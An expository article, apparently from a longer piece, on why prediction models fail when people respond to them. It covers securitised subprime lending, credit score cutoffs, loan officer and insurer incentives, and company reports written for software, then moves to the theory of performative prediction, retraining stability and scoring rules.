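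Rajan and colleagues next fitted a default model to about 267,500 loans issued between 1997 and 2000, when lenders sold only about 35 percent of subprime loans. The model estimated each borrower's probability of default within two years from her credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and level of documentation. They then applied the same formula to later loans. In the table, the predicted rate is the actual rate minus the average error they reported.

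| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The average credit score rose from 603 in 2000 to 639 in 2004, and a higher score lowers the predicted risk. Actual defaults also fell up to 2003, but by less than the model predicted. After that they rose steeply while the predictions hardly moved. The actual figure for 2006 loans is probably too low, because the data stop in May 2008, before some of those loans were two years old.

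An error that grows every year could have many causes, so the pattern across borrowers matters more than the average. The model's errors were largest for people with low scores and small down payments, as the theory predicts. For loans made in 2006, a score 70 points higher went with an error about 8 points smaller. Rajan and colleagues also compared loans with full documentation of income and assets to loans with little or none, where a loan officer could learn more in person. For this test they refitted the model each year on all earlier loans. The average error for 2006 was 20.1 points on low-documentation loans and 9.8 on full-documentation loans.

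They also ran a placebo test, which repeats the method on a period when the supposed cause was absent. Models fitted to low-documentation loans from the first years of the data predicted defaults on the 1999 and 2000 loans with an error of about one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. So using old loans to predict defaults on new ones does not by itself produce large errors.

Borrowers might instead have gamed the system by inflating their credit scores. An inflated score should drop soon after the loan is granted. But in a second dataset that followed borrowers' scores over time, such drops were more common among people with high scores, while the prediction errors were largest among people with low ones. Selling loans might also have given lenders cheaper funding, which made it profitable to lend to riskier people. But lenders that knowingly take on a wider range of risks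 should charge a wider range of interest rates, and the range of interest rates narrowed.

*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), the journal version published six years later, describes the lost information as "unreported" instead of soft. This widens the argument to include things that lenders may have known about a borrower and could have documented, but had no reason to pass on. The paper also reports that interest rates became worse predictors of default as securitisation grew. Rates came to depend mostly on the facts already in the file and less on the loan officer's judgment.

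### House prices, loan sales and the model

The most serious rival explanation is that American house prices collapsed while many of these loans were outstanding. A borrower who loses her job can usually sell the house and repay the loan, unless the house is worth less than the debt. Rajan and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the model the actual change in house prices in each state over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. With yearly refitting, the error fell from 8.3 points to 4.9 for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 for 2006 loans. House prices therefore account for about 40 percent of the first error and 60 percent of the second. They don't explain the errors on loans from 2001 to 2004, because national house prices were still higher two years after those loans than when they were made.

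Palmer (2023), in *An IV Hazard Model of Loan Default*, reached a similar figure by another method. He asked why subprime loans made in 2006 and 2007 defaulted so much more often than those made in 2003. Falling house prices cause defaults, but defaults also push prices down, so a simple correlation would mix the two effects. To isolate price changes that subprime lending had not caused, Palmer used the size of each city's housing cycle in the 1980s, before such lending was common. He found that exposure to falling prices explained about 60 percent of the differences in default rates between loans made in different years, and changes in the kinds of loans on offer explained about 30 percent. If borrowers from 2003 had faced the same prices as borrowers from 2006, about 17 percent of them would have defaulted each year instead of 8 percent. The 30 percent includes any decline in unrecorded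 borrower quality that accompanied the new kinds of loans, so careless screening may account for some of it, but the estimate doesn't show how much.

Another objection is that default models often fail, whether or not lenders sell their loans to private investors. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, fitted a separate model to mortgages from each year between 2004 and 2016 and used it to predict defaults among loans from each of the other years. Their data included loans to all kinds of borrowers and loans that banks had kept. A model fitted to home-purchase loans from 2007 overpredicted defaults among 2015 loans by 363 percent, and one fitted to 2015 loans underpredicted defaults among 2007 loans by 84 percent. Even a model fitted to 2006 loans missed 37 percent of the defaults among 2007 loans.

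The errors persisted after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared, and even when the model included the actual later path of house prices, interest rates and unemployment. With that information, a model fitted to 2009 purchase loans still overpredicted defaults in 2015 by 42 percent. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees and can capture more complicated patterns than a standard formula, usually did worse. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in how the recorded facts relate to the events that later push people into default. A loan with no down payment is much riskier just before a fall in house prices than before a rise. Compared with borrowers who put down at least 40 percent, those who put down nothing were about 18 percentage points more likely to default if they borrowed in 2007, but only 0.9 points more likely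 if they bought a home in 2016.

This makes a model's failure weaker evidence that lenders were careless, but it doesn't refute the account by Rajan and colleagues. Less screening can only make a model underpredict defaults, while Kiefer and Mayock found large errors in both directions, so they were partly studying something else. Lenders also kept selling loans after 2008. In the first nine months of 2019, only 2 percent of new first mortgages went into private securities, but 61 percent went to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Ginnie Mae, which are backed by the American government. Those buyers are few and well informed, which probably makes it harder for a lender to pass on bad loans unnoticed.

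The loss of soft information probably did make predictions worse, but by much less than the headline errors. The best evidence comes from 2003 and 2004, before the fall in house prices could matter much. With yearly refitting, errors on low-documentation loans were larger than those on full-documentation loans by 1.0 point in 2003 and 1.7 points in 2004. There was no clear difference in 2001 or 2002. This comparison may understate the effect, because it misses any soft information that lenders also stopped collecting about fully documented borrowers. It may also overstate it, because low-documentation loans grew from 24 percent of the sample in 2000 to 41 percent in 2004, and riskier people may have moved into them.

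None of these studies separates the effect of selling loans from the effect of using models to value them, and the two worked together. Selling gave lenders a reason to spend less on screening. The buyers' reliance on scores and loan-to-value ratios determined which information was still worth collecting. A lender that sold most of its loans had no reason to ask about a borrower's job if the answer could not change the price. Rajan and colleagues warn people who fit models that adding more years of old data can make the problem worse, because it mixes loans from lenders who screened with loans from lenders who didn't.

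### A cutoff that made the higher score riskier

American mortgage borrowers with a credit score of 620 have defaulted more often than borrowers with 619, although a higher score is supposed to mean less risk. Lenders also made noticeably more loans at 620. Applicants with the two scores are almost identical, so the difference must come from how lenders treated them.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, attributed the jump in defaults at a credit score of 620 to loan sales. In their account, investors bought loans more readily at 620 and above, so lenders screened borrowers at or just above that score less carefully. Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, replied that the main data behind this result covered only loans that lenders had sold, and so could not show whether the share sold rises at 620. Using data that included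 unsold loans, they found jumps in lending and default at both 620 and 660, but no matching jump in the share sold. The jumps in default also continued in 2008 and 2009, after the private securitization market had shut down.

Their explanation is a rule about the score. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told lenders to use score cutoffs to decide how carefully to examine an application, and underwriting software spread the rule through the industry. Lenders examined an applicant with a score of 619 closely and rejected her if they found a problem, but they checked an applicant with 620 less carefully. The borrowers approved at 619 were therefore a better selection than those approved at 620.

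In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) used data on both sold and unsold loans and again found that securitisation affected screening, but only for subprime loans with low documentation. Bubb and Kaufman had already objected to singling out such loans, because the amount of paperwork a lender demands is part of its screening. The same objection applies to the documentation comparison by Rajan and colleagues.

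If Bubb and Kaufman are right, lenders could have produced the anomaly at 620 without selling any loans, just by using the score to decide which applications to check more closely. Their explanation doesn't imply that the rule was a mistake, since checking applications costs money and it makes sense to spend more of it on people with low scores. But anyone who later fits a model to the approved loans will find that risk rises as scores pass 620, and could wrongly conclude that a lower score makes a borrower safer.

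### When the person entering the data is paid by the result

Recorded facts are only as reliable as the people who enter them. A bank could respond to careless screening by taking decisions away from its loan officers and lending on hard information alone. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied almost 250,000 consumer loan applications under such a system. The officers could not overrule the rating, but they earned more if they made more loans, and they manipulated the information that went into the rating.

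An earlier draft by Berg, Puri and Rocholl describes how loan officers reran applications that fell short of the cutoff, changing the entries until they passed. Loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default. The bank could add the number of attempts to its model, but officers who heard about this could do their trial calculations on paper, and the count would soon predict default less well.

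A change in pay alone can make data predict less well. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, examined an experiment in which a company moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The officers made 31 percent more loans, the average loan grew by 15 percent, and the default rate rose by 28 percent. A model fitted to loans from salaried officers would have had no feature to account for the change.

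American health insurers have a similar incentive. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, lets its members join private plans, called Medicare Advantage. It pays those plans according to a risk score, which a model calculates by predicting each member's costs from recorded diagnoses, so that plans don't lose money by accepting sick people. A plan can therefore earn more by recording more diagnoses, even if its members are no sicker. The economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton estimated in 2020 that members of private plans had risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare, where most payments to doctors don't depend on diagnoses.

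The extra diagnoses can be accurate, since a plan that searches carefully will find real conditions that a busy doctor would have left out of the record. But the payment model gets its weights from patients in traditional Medicare, where a doctor often records a condition because it needs treatment. When a plan records every condition it can find, the same diagnosis will include milder and cheaper cases, and Medicare overpays for them.

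### Company reports written for software

Companies know that investors now use software to read their financial reports, and they can choose their words accordingly. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) looked for signs of this in about 360,000 annual and quarterly reports that American companies filed between 2003 and 2016.

Cao and colleagues first needed to know which companies' reports were being read by software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, publishes the reports online and kept a log of each download with the internet address it came from. The researchers counted an address as a machine if it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in one day or was marked in the log as a web crawler. They then used past downloads to estimate how much machine readership each company could expect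 for its next report. The measure is an upper limit, because somebody may download reports in bulk and never analyse them. It still seems to reflect real machine readership, since trading began sooner after the release of reports that machines downloaded more.

Companies that expected more machine readers made their reports easier for software to process. When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between reports, an index of machine readability was 0.24 standard deviations higher. Other downloads had no meaningful connection with readability. More readable reports help investors, who get the same facts with fewer errors.

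Changes in wording are more troubling. Many investment programs estimated the mood of a report by counting negative words. For years they took these words from a general dictionary compiled at Harvard for psychology, which can misjudge accounting language. "Liability", for example, sounds bad in ordinary speech but appears in every balance sheet. In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published lists of words that are negative in finance, which became a standard tool for researchers and investment firms. Companies could then look up which words would count against them.

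Cao and colleagues used the publication date as a natural test. If companies were writing for software, those with many machine readers should have begun to avoid the words on the finance list after 2011, but not the words that only the Harvard dictionary treats as negative. Up to 2010, the gap between the two kinds of words followed the same trend in the third of companies with the most machine downloads and the third with the fewest. After 2011, the companies with the most machine downloads cut back on the finance list's negative words relative to the Harvard-only words. They also used fewer words from the companion lists for uncertainty and legal trouble.

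A general move towards cheerful language would not explain this, since it should have affected both dictionaries and both groups of companies. It is harder to rule out that companies were writing for human analysts at the most technically advanced investment firms, who may also have learned from the new lists. The practical consequence would be much the same. When a company whose business has not changed replaces a listed word with a milder one, its report gets a better score from a program that counts words, and a given count of negative words now goes with worse news than before. The shift in vocabulary does not measure how much accuracy investors lost as a result.

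The companies' executives also seem to have adjusted their voices. Cao and colleagues ran recordings of conference calls with investors through software that rates emotion in speech, and executives at companies with more machine readers sounded more positive and excited.

The study's data end in 2016, because the SEC had stopped releasing newer download logs, so they cover a period when many programs used public word lists. A large language model has no such list and can recognise bad news in mild words, but a company can still run a draft through similar software and revise it until the rating improves. Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some investor-relations departments were already testing their drafts this way.

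## What happens when a model is retrained on behaviour it caused

As people adjust to each new version of a model, retraining can go on indefinitely or settle on a stable version. The outcome depends mainly on how strongly people respond.

### A forecast that moves its own target

Perdomo and colleagues represent a model by its parameters, written θ, which are numbers such as the weight on card balance. D(θ) stands for the data that result from using model θ, after people have responded to it. The loss, ℓ(z; θ), is the penalty for the error that model θ makes on a single record z. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it causes:

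PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z drawn from D(θ)

The model appears twice in this formula because it determines both the predictions and the records used to test them. Ordinary training uses a fixed set of records, so it accounts only for the model's effect on the predictions.

Suppose a video site forecasts how many minutes a week its users will spend on a new kind of clip, and shows the clips more prominently when the forecast is high. The model is a single number, θ, and users watch for 10 + 0.5θ minutes on average. The site measures error by the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so the best forecast for any fixed set of records is the average watch time in those records.

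The site first forecasts 0 minutes of viewing, and users watch for 10. It retrains and forecasts 10, but the extra prominence raises viewing to 15. It then forecasts 15, and users watch for 17.5. The forecasts approach 20. A model that forecasts 20 is performatively stable because that forecast leads to exactly 20 minutes of viewing.

The result changes if users respond more strongly. The table also shows what happens if each extra minute of forecast viewing adds 1.2 minutes of actual viewing, or removes one minute, perhaps because the site puts more advertisements on clips it expects to be popular.

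| Version | Adds 0.5 | Adds 1.2 | Removes 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 22 | 0 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 10 |
| 5 | 18.75 | 53.7 | 0 |
| 6 | 19.4 | 74.4 | 10 |

In the middle case, the only forecast that would come true is −50 minutes, and retraining moves the forecasts away from it. A real site would reach a limit, because users have only so many hours. If viewing cannot exceed 200 minutes, the forecasts rise to 200 and stay there. They are then accurate, although using the model has raised viewing from 10 minutes to 200.

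### Why a stable model may not be the best one

In these terms, a stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data it causes, and an optimal model has the lowest performative risk. An owner can check for stability using only data from the model already in use, but checking for optimality requires comparing every possible model on the data each one would cause. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this makes an optimal model much harder to find, and hard to recognise even when the owner has one.

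For the video site, 20 is both stable and optimal. The stable and optimal predictions differ if a model can make outcomes easier to predict, as in a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues. Recast as lending, the example has two types of applicant. Without any model, 65 percent of the first type and 35 percent of the second would repay. A good score brings a cheaper loan, so an applicant's real chance of repaying rises by one percentage point for every four points that the model's estimate is above 50 percent. It falls at the same rate when the estimate is below 50 percent.

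If the lender keeps retraining, its forecast for the first type settles at 70 percent, and 70 percent repay. A forecast of 80 percent would be too high, since only 72.5 percent would then repay, but it would lower the average squared error from 0.210 to 0.205 (with matching forecasts for the second type). The error falls because outcomes with a 72.5 percent chance are slightly more predictable than outcomes with a 70 percent chance, and this gain outweighs the error from forecasting too high. If a lender found this better model and then kept retraining, its forecast would drift back to 70 percent. In extreme cases, the stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

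### The condition for retraining to settle

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The size of the shift is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance the records would have to move to turn one dataset into the other. The smoothness constant, β, limits how much a shift in the records can change the slope of the loss. The strong convexity constant, γ, is the least curvature the loss can have. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply on both sides of the best model, and only a large change in the data can move that model far.

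The proof follows a change in the model through one round. If the model changes by one unit, the data shift by at most ε. This changes the slope of the loss at the old best model by at most εβ. Because the loss curves by at least γ, the best model moves by at most εβ/γ. Later papers call this ratio ρ. If ρ is below 1, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ. With squared error, β and γ are equal, so ρ for the video site is the size of the response, which is 0.5, 1.2 or 1.

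Convergence can be very slow when ρ is close to 1. Cutting the distance to 1 percent of its original size takes 7 rounds if each round halves it, but 459 rounds if each round leaves 99 percent of it. A bank that retrained every month would need 38 years to complete 459 rounds.

If the loss has no curvature, retraining may never settle, however weakly outcomes respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the model is a number between −1 and 1, and the loss is proportional to that number times the outcome. If the outcome is even slightly positive, the best model is −1. Using −1 makes the outcome slightly negative, so the best model becomes +1, and retraining switches between the two extremes for ever.

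Owners can add curvature to the loss by penalising large parameters, which is already common practice. For example, if the video site whose users watch 1.2 more minutes for each extra minute forecast adds a penalty of 0.5θ² to its loss, its forecasts settle at 33.3 minutes, but users watch for 50. The penalty stops the forecasts from growing without limit, but it leaves an error of 16.7 minutes that further retraining won't correct.

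Stable and optimal models are also close together when the data respond weakly to the model and the loss is strongly curved. The distance between them is at most 2ε/γ times the most the loss can change when a record shifts by one unit, where ε measures how strongly the data respond and γ measures how strongly the loss is curved. An owner in this position loses little by settling for a stable model.

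To test the theory, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using real credit records for 18,357 people. They assumed that borrowers could adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, and would do so in proportion to each feature's weight in the model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the assumed response was weak and failed to settle when it was very strong. Only the weakest response they tried met the theorem's condition, so retraining can settle in cases the theorem does not cover. The researchers chose the strength of the response themselves, so the simulation does not measure how strongly real borrowers respond.

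### Slow reactions and habits

In this basic framework, everyone responds fully before the owner retrains. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the data depend on the previous round's data as well as on the current model. In one of its examples, only part of the population responds to the newest model, and the rest behaves as it did before.

When users react slowly, the forecasts may settle where they otherwise wouldn't, or the same outcome may just take longer. Suppose half of the site's users respond in each round, and viewing starts at zero. If each extra minute of forecast adds half a minute of viewing, the forecasts still approach 20, but they pass through 5, 8.75 and 11.6 first. If it adds 1.2 minutes, the forecasts still grow without limit, only more slowly, because each increase in the forecast still leads to a larger increase in viewing.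 If it removes a minute, the forecasts no longer alternate between 0 and 10, because the slower response keeps the site from overshooting, and the second forecast is 5, which is correct.

Habits make retraining less likely to settle. Suppose each minute of forecast viewing adds 0.6 minutes of actual viewing, and each minute of viewing last month adds another 0.6. The forecasts would settle if only one of these effects were present. But the retrained forecast equals last month's viewing, so the two effects add up to 1.2 and the forecasts grow without limit. Brown and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that retraining must meet a stricter condition to settle when past behaviour affects current behaviour. With squared error, the sensitivity to the model and to past data must be below 0.5 instead of below 1.

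An owner could wait for people to finish responding before retraining the model, but this would not help in the example with habits. If the site holds its forecast fixed, each minute of forecast first adds 0.6 minutes of viewing, which become a habit that adds 0.36, then 0.216, and so on, for a total of 1.5 minutes. Brown and colleagues found that, where convergence is possible, waiting can reduce the number of retrainings but does not generally produce a stable model sooner.

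Brown and colleagues also studied groups that learn about a new model at different speeds, so that some applicants are still responding to a rule the bank has already replaced. In an early version of the paper, they simulated three such groups with the same credit records. When the groups responded strongly, the models cycled, which had not happened in the simulation without memory. If the weights in a bank's model rise and fall repeatedly, the cause may therefore be delayed reactions to earlier versions of the model.

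### When no fast method can find the stable model

Retraining is only one way to look for a stable model. When retraining moved away from −50, a line of algebra could still find that number. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that even a better method is unlikely to find a stable model in every case where ρ is above 1.

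They showed that the problem is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but no known method finds it quickly in every case. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Finding an equilibrium in a general game is also PPAD-complete.

The result holds even for squared error and a response that is a straight-line function of the model, like that of the site's users. The problem is hard because many parameters have upper and lower limits. If the owner knew which parameters would end up at a limit, it could work out the others with ordinary algebra. But with 50 parameters, each at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, there are more than 10²³ combinations.

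Some methods learn about the population only by trying a model and seeing what retraining would produce next. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that when the population's responses are nonlinear, the number of trials any such method needs can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of parameters, however much computing power the model's owner has.

Finding a stable model becomes hard abruptly as ρ rises above 1. Fast methods still exist when ρ exceeds 1 by a tiny amount, but the problem becomes hard once the excess is roughly proportional to the precision the owner wants. These are worst cases, and a typical lender's problem may be much easier. Anagnostides and colleagues left open whether the stable model is hard to find in ordinary strategic classification, where applicants spend money or effort to change their features, and they suspect that it may be easier. Finding the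 optimal rule in that setting is known to be hard, and they proved that it is hard even to find a rule that the owner can't improve by changing its decision about one type of applicant at a time.

### Stability from a mixture of models

An owner can avoid these difficulties by using several models instead of one. The proof in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses regret, a measure from the theory of learning over time. Regret is the total loss of the models an owner has used, minus the total loss the best single model would have had on the same records. A no-regret method is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever data arrive.

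Retraining has this property if the loss is strongly curved and the owner fits each version to all the records it has collected, not just the latest batch. For the site whose forecasts alternated between 0 and 10, this ends the alternation at the third forecast. The first two forecasts produce 10 minutes and 0 minutes of viewing, so the third is the average, 5 minutes, and that forecast produces 5 minutes of viewing.

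Retraining need not, in general, settle on a single model. In Farina and Perdomo's approach, the owner keeps every version and picks one at random for each decision. They call this mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture causes. Low regret means that the owner's models did nearly as well as the best single model on the records they caused. This is almost the same condition as stability, so the proof is short. The records are only samples, but the effect of chance averages out over many rounds. The proof does not depend on how people respond, so it holds even if they respond strongly, change suddenly or remember earlier models. It also applies when several owners retrain at once.

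A mixture of forecasts may be necessary when a small change in the forecast can make the outcome jump. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, much like the road that drivers avoid when it is forecast to be busy. Retraining on the latest outcome gives forecasts of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. Retraining on all past outcomes gives 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, which approaches one half. About half of the outcomes are then 1, and no single forecast would have had a lower squared error on them than one half. But one half isn't stable when used alone, because if the owner forecast it every time, the outcome would always be 0, and retraining on those records would bring the forecast down to 0.

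The guarantee only compares the mixture with other models on data that the mixture has already shaped, and a different model might have produced better data. If the site's users respond with 1.2 minutes up to a ceiling of 200, retraining on all past records still moves the forecasts towards 200, but more slowly. A lender that used a mixture would also give identical applicants different answers, depending on which model it happened to draw.

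A social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year, so it has few chances to try different models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, found a method that needs far fewer releases than earlier ones. It uses the data from each release to rule out a large part of the remaining possibilities. The number of releases grows roughly as d·log(1/e), where d is the number of parameters and e is the error the owner will accept. With 10 parameters and an error of 0.001, the formula gives about 70, before constants and smaller factors. For earlier methods, the number grew as a power of 1/e, and 1/e is 1,000 in this example. Farina and Perdomo also proved that, when high precision is required, no method can do much better in the worst case.

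Their second result is that, if ρ is 1 or less, the owner can get a single stable model by averaging the parameters of all the models in the mixture that this method produces. This works even when ρ is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can alternate for ever.

### Cutoffs and prediction ranges

Farina and Perdomo argue that the older condition, that outcomes respond weakly and smoothly to changes in the model, rarely holds in practice because so many decisions use cutoffs. If a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, a tiny change in the model can move a student across it and sharply change her real chance of graduating.

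Even if each person's outcome jumps at a cutoff, the data as a whole may not. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) consider a bank with a credit cutoff, where getting a loan changes a person's probability of default by λ. If the bank moves the cutoff slightly, only people between the old and new cutoffs are affected. The sensitivity of the data is therefore at most λ times the highest density of applicants at any score. With scores from 0 to 1 and applicants spread evenly, a loan that changes default risk by 10 percentage points gives a sensitivity of 0.1. If 12 percent of applicants instead fell in a band 0.01 wide, the sensitivity could be as high as 1.2. Farina and Perdomo's objection is therefore strongest where many people have nearly the same score, which gaming can cause at the cutoff.

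Mahrous and Di Pietro mainly study how to put a reliable margin of error on a prediction when the data change in response to the model. The standard method, conformal prediction, sets aside some records, measures the model's errors on them, and makes its ranges wide enough to include, say, 90 percent of the outcomes. About 90 percent of future outcomes will then fall within their ranges, provided they come from the same process as the records. Retraining breaks that assumption because the data change again in response to the new model.

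The ranges provably stay nearly valid if the model is close to stable. If its distance from the stable model is e, the share of outcomes inside the ranges falls short of the target by at most L times e. For example, if L is 0.5 and the distance is 0.04, ranges built to contain 90 percent of outcomes would contain at least 88 percent of outcomes at the stable model.

The amount of data needed to get close enough grows as 1/(1 − L)², so it is four times as much when L is 0.5 as when L is 0, and 100 times as much when L is 0.9. When L is 1 or more, no method that works from a limited number of records can guarantee useful ranges in every case. The proof uses two hypothetical populations. In one, the default rate is always slightly above the forecast, and retraining drives it up until almost everybody defaults. In the other, it is always slightly below, and eventually almost nobody defaults.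 If the difference is small enough, the lender can't tell from its records which population it has, and any range that suits one stable outcome fails for the other.

The meaning of the limit of 1 depends on the scale used to measure the distance between models, so it is not a universal constant that a bank could check. The problem arises only because the guarantee is about a stable model that the bank has not yet reached. If the bank stops retraining and people have finished responding, it can collect fresh records under the current model and calculate ordinary ranges from them, whatever the value of L.

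### The claim that exploitation undermines itself

These results concern whether a model stops changing as it is retrained. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, that when designers treat the world as fixed, the harder their AI system exploits patterns in past data, the faster other people, institutions and algorithms adapt and make those patterns obsolete. They call this the self-undermining property and expect it to get worse as systems become more capable, because exploiting patterns more deeply gives others a stronger reason to adapt.

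Their formal definition is narrower. A system has the property if the small change that most improves its performance on historical data makes its performance worse once others have responded. To show when this happens, they split the effect of a change into two parts:

total effect = gain if nobody responds + effect of the responses

Suppose a change to a lender's model would save it $3 million if applicants behaved as before, but each percent of applicants who game the new version costs it $2 million. The lender gains $1 million if 1 percent game it and loses $1 million if 2 percent do. In both cases, an estimate based on the old records would show a $3 million saving.

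The argument is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. Trivedi and colleagues assume that people's responses hurt the system's owner and outweigh the direct gain. They show that both can be true of a system that keeps improving on old data, but they don't show how often this happens. They also use "aggressive" in the claim to mean how hard the system exploits a pattern, but in the proof to mean how strongly other people respond. The strength of that response may depend less on how hard the system exploits the pattern than on whether people know the rule and are able to change.

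The proof also contains no measure of time, so it can't show that people adapt faster when a model relies more heavily on a pattern. A larger response isn't necessarily quicker. In Brown and colleagues' example where part of the population responds in each round, the same share responds however heavily the model relies on the pattern. Heavier reliance does more damage in the first round, but people take just as long to finish adapting. Heavier reliance could speed up adaptation if a bigger reward led more people to study the model, which is plausible but would have to be measured.

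The Kenyan phone experiment is good evidence for the narrower property. The ordinary rules were slightly more accurate than the manipulation-robust ones on past behaviour, but clearly less accurate once people could see the rules that set their pay. The experiment did not test whether people adapted sooner when the rules relied more heavily on a behaviour.

Trivedi and colleagues' examples are less convincing on this point. They cite research suggesting that people who rely on satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, and that automatic text suggestions make writing more uniform. These may be harms, but they don't show a system defeating itself. People who can't find their way without navigation will use it more, and uniform writing should be easier to predict. Another example is car insurance priced by monitoring how people drive. If drivers respond by braking more gently and having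 fewer accidents, the insurer gains, contrary to the assumption in the proof.

Trivedi and colleagues also consider the objection that a capable system could predict how others will adapt. They reply that large deployments create situations with no precedent, that people may react to the prediction itself, and that there are too many interacting parties to model. The first point is strong when a system is unlike any before it, but weaker for routine scoring, where an owner can try a model on a small scale and measure the response, as the researchers did in Kenya. Farina and Perdomo's results weaken both the objection and the reply, because the owner in their setting reaches a stable mixture without predicting anyone's response, though there is no guarantee that the mixture performs well.

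A model's owner could test the claim about speed by giving the same feature a different weight in each of several comparable towns and recording how many months the feature takes to lose half of its predictive value. If the claim is right, this should take less time where the weight is larger. Neither the examples from Trivedi and colleagues nor the Kenyan experiment makes that comparison.

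## Predictions that influence the outcome they are graded on

Retraining fits a model to past outcomes. A forecaster who can foresee how people will react to a forecast can also reduce its error by publishing whichever forecast makes the outcome easiest to predict.

### A forecast that could break a bank

Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability p that a certain bank will fail within a year. Alarming forecasts lead depositors to withdraw their money, so the real probability of failure becomes

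q = 0.2 + 0.6p

The only self-consistent forecast, one that is still right after people have reacted to it, is 0.5. But if the newspaper pays its forecaster more for a lower squared error, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0, the forecaster earns more on average by publishing 0 or 1. A forecast of 0.5 has an error of 0.25 whether or not the bank fails. If the forecaster publishes 0, the bank fails with probability 0.2, and the error is 1 if it fails and 0 if it survives, for an average of 0.20. Publishing 1 raises the probability of failure to 0.8 and also gives an average error of 0.20.

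Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, split the expected error into two parts, which shows where the gain comes from:

expected squared error = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part of the error is misprediction, the gap between the forecast and the real probability. The second is uncertainty, the error that would remain even if the forecaster knew that probability exactly.

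| Forecast (p) | Real probability (q) | Misprediction | Uncertainty | Expected error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Repeated retraining would settle on the self-consistent forecast, which is stable but has the largest expected error of any forecast. The forecaster earns the same from either extreme forecast, but the bank's chance of failing is 20 percent under one and 80 percent under the other.

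Tsoy and colleagues proved that if each percentage point added to the forecast for a yes-or-no outcome raises its real probability by at least half a point, a forecast of 0% or 100% always has the lowest expected error.

### Where the guarantee of honesty fails

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast against what happened. The rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Squared error is strictly proper when the forecast has no effect on the outcome. If a forecaster reports probability p for an event but believes its probability is q, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if p equals q. The logarithm of the probability the forecast gave the actual outcome is also a strictly proper score,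 and developers use it to train language models to predict text.

Proper scoring rules guarantee honest forecasts only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Most work on scoring rules assumes this, and McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956, according to Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that every strictly proper rule can fail without it. Under any such rule, people may react so that the only self-consistent forecast, meaning one that matches the outcome probabilities it produces, scores worse than some other forecast. Under fairly general assumptions about how people react, a self-consistent forecast that leaves any doubt about the outcome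 almost never has the best expected score.

This is because misprediction grows with the square of the exaggeration, while uncertainty usually falls in direct proportion to it. A slight exaggeration therefore usually reduces uncertainty by more than it increases misprediction. The lender whose retrained forecast settled at 70 percent could have lowered its expected error by forecasting 80 percent, even though its applicants responded only weakly.

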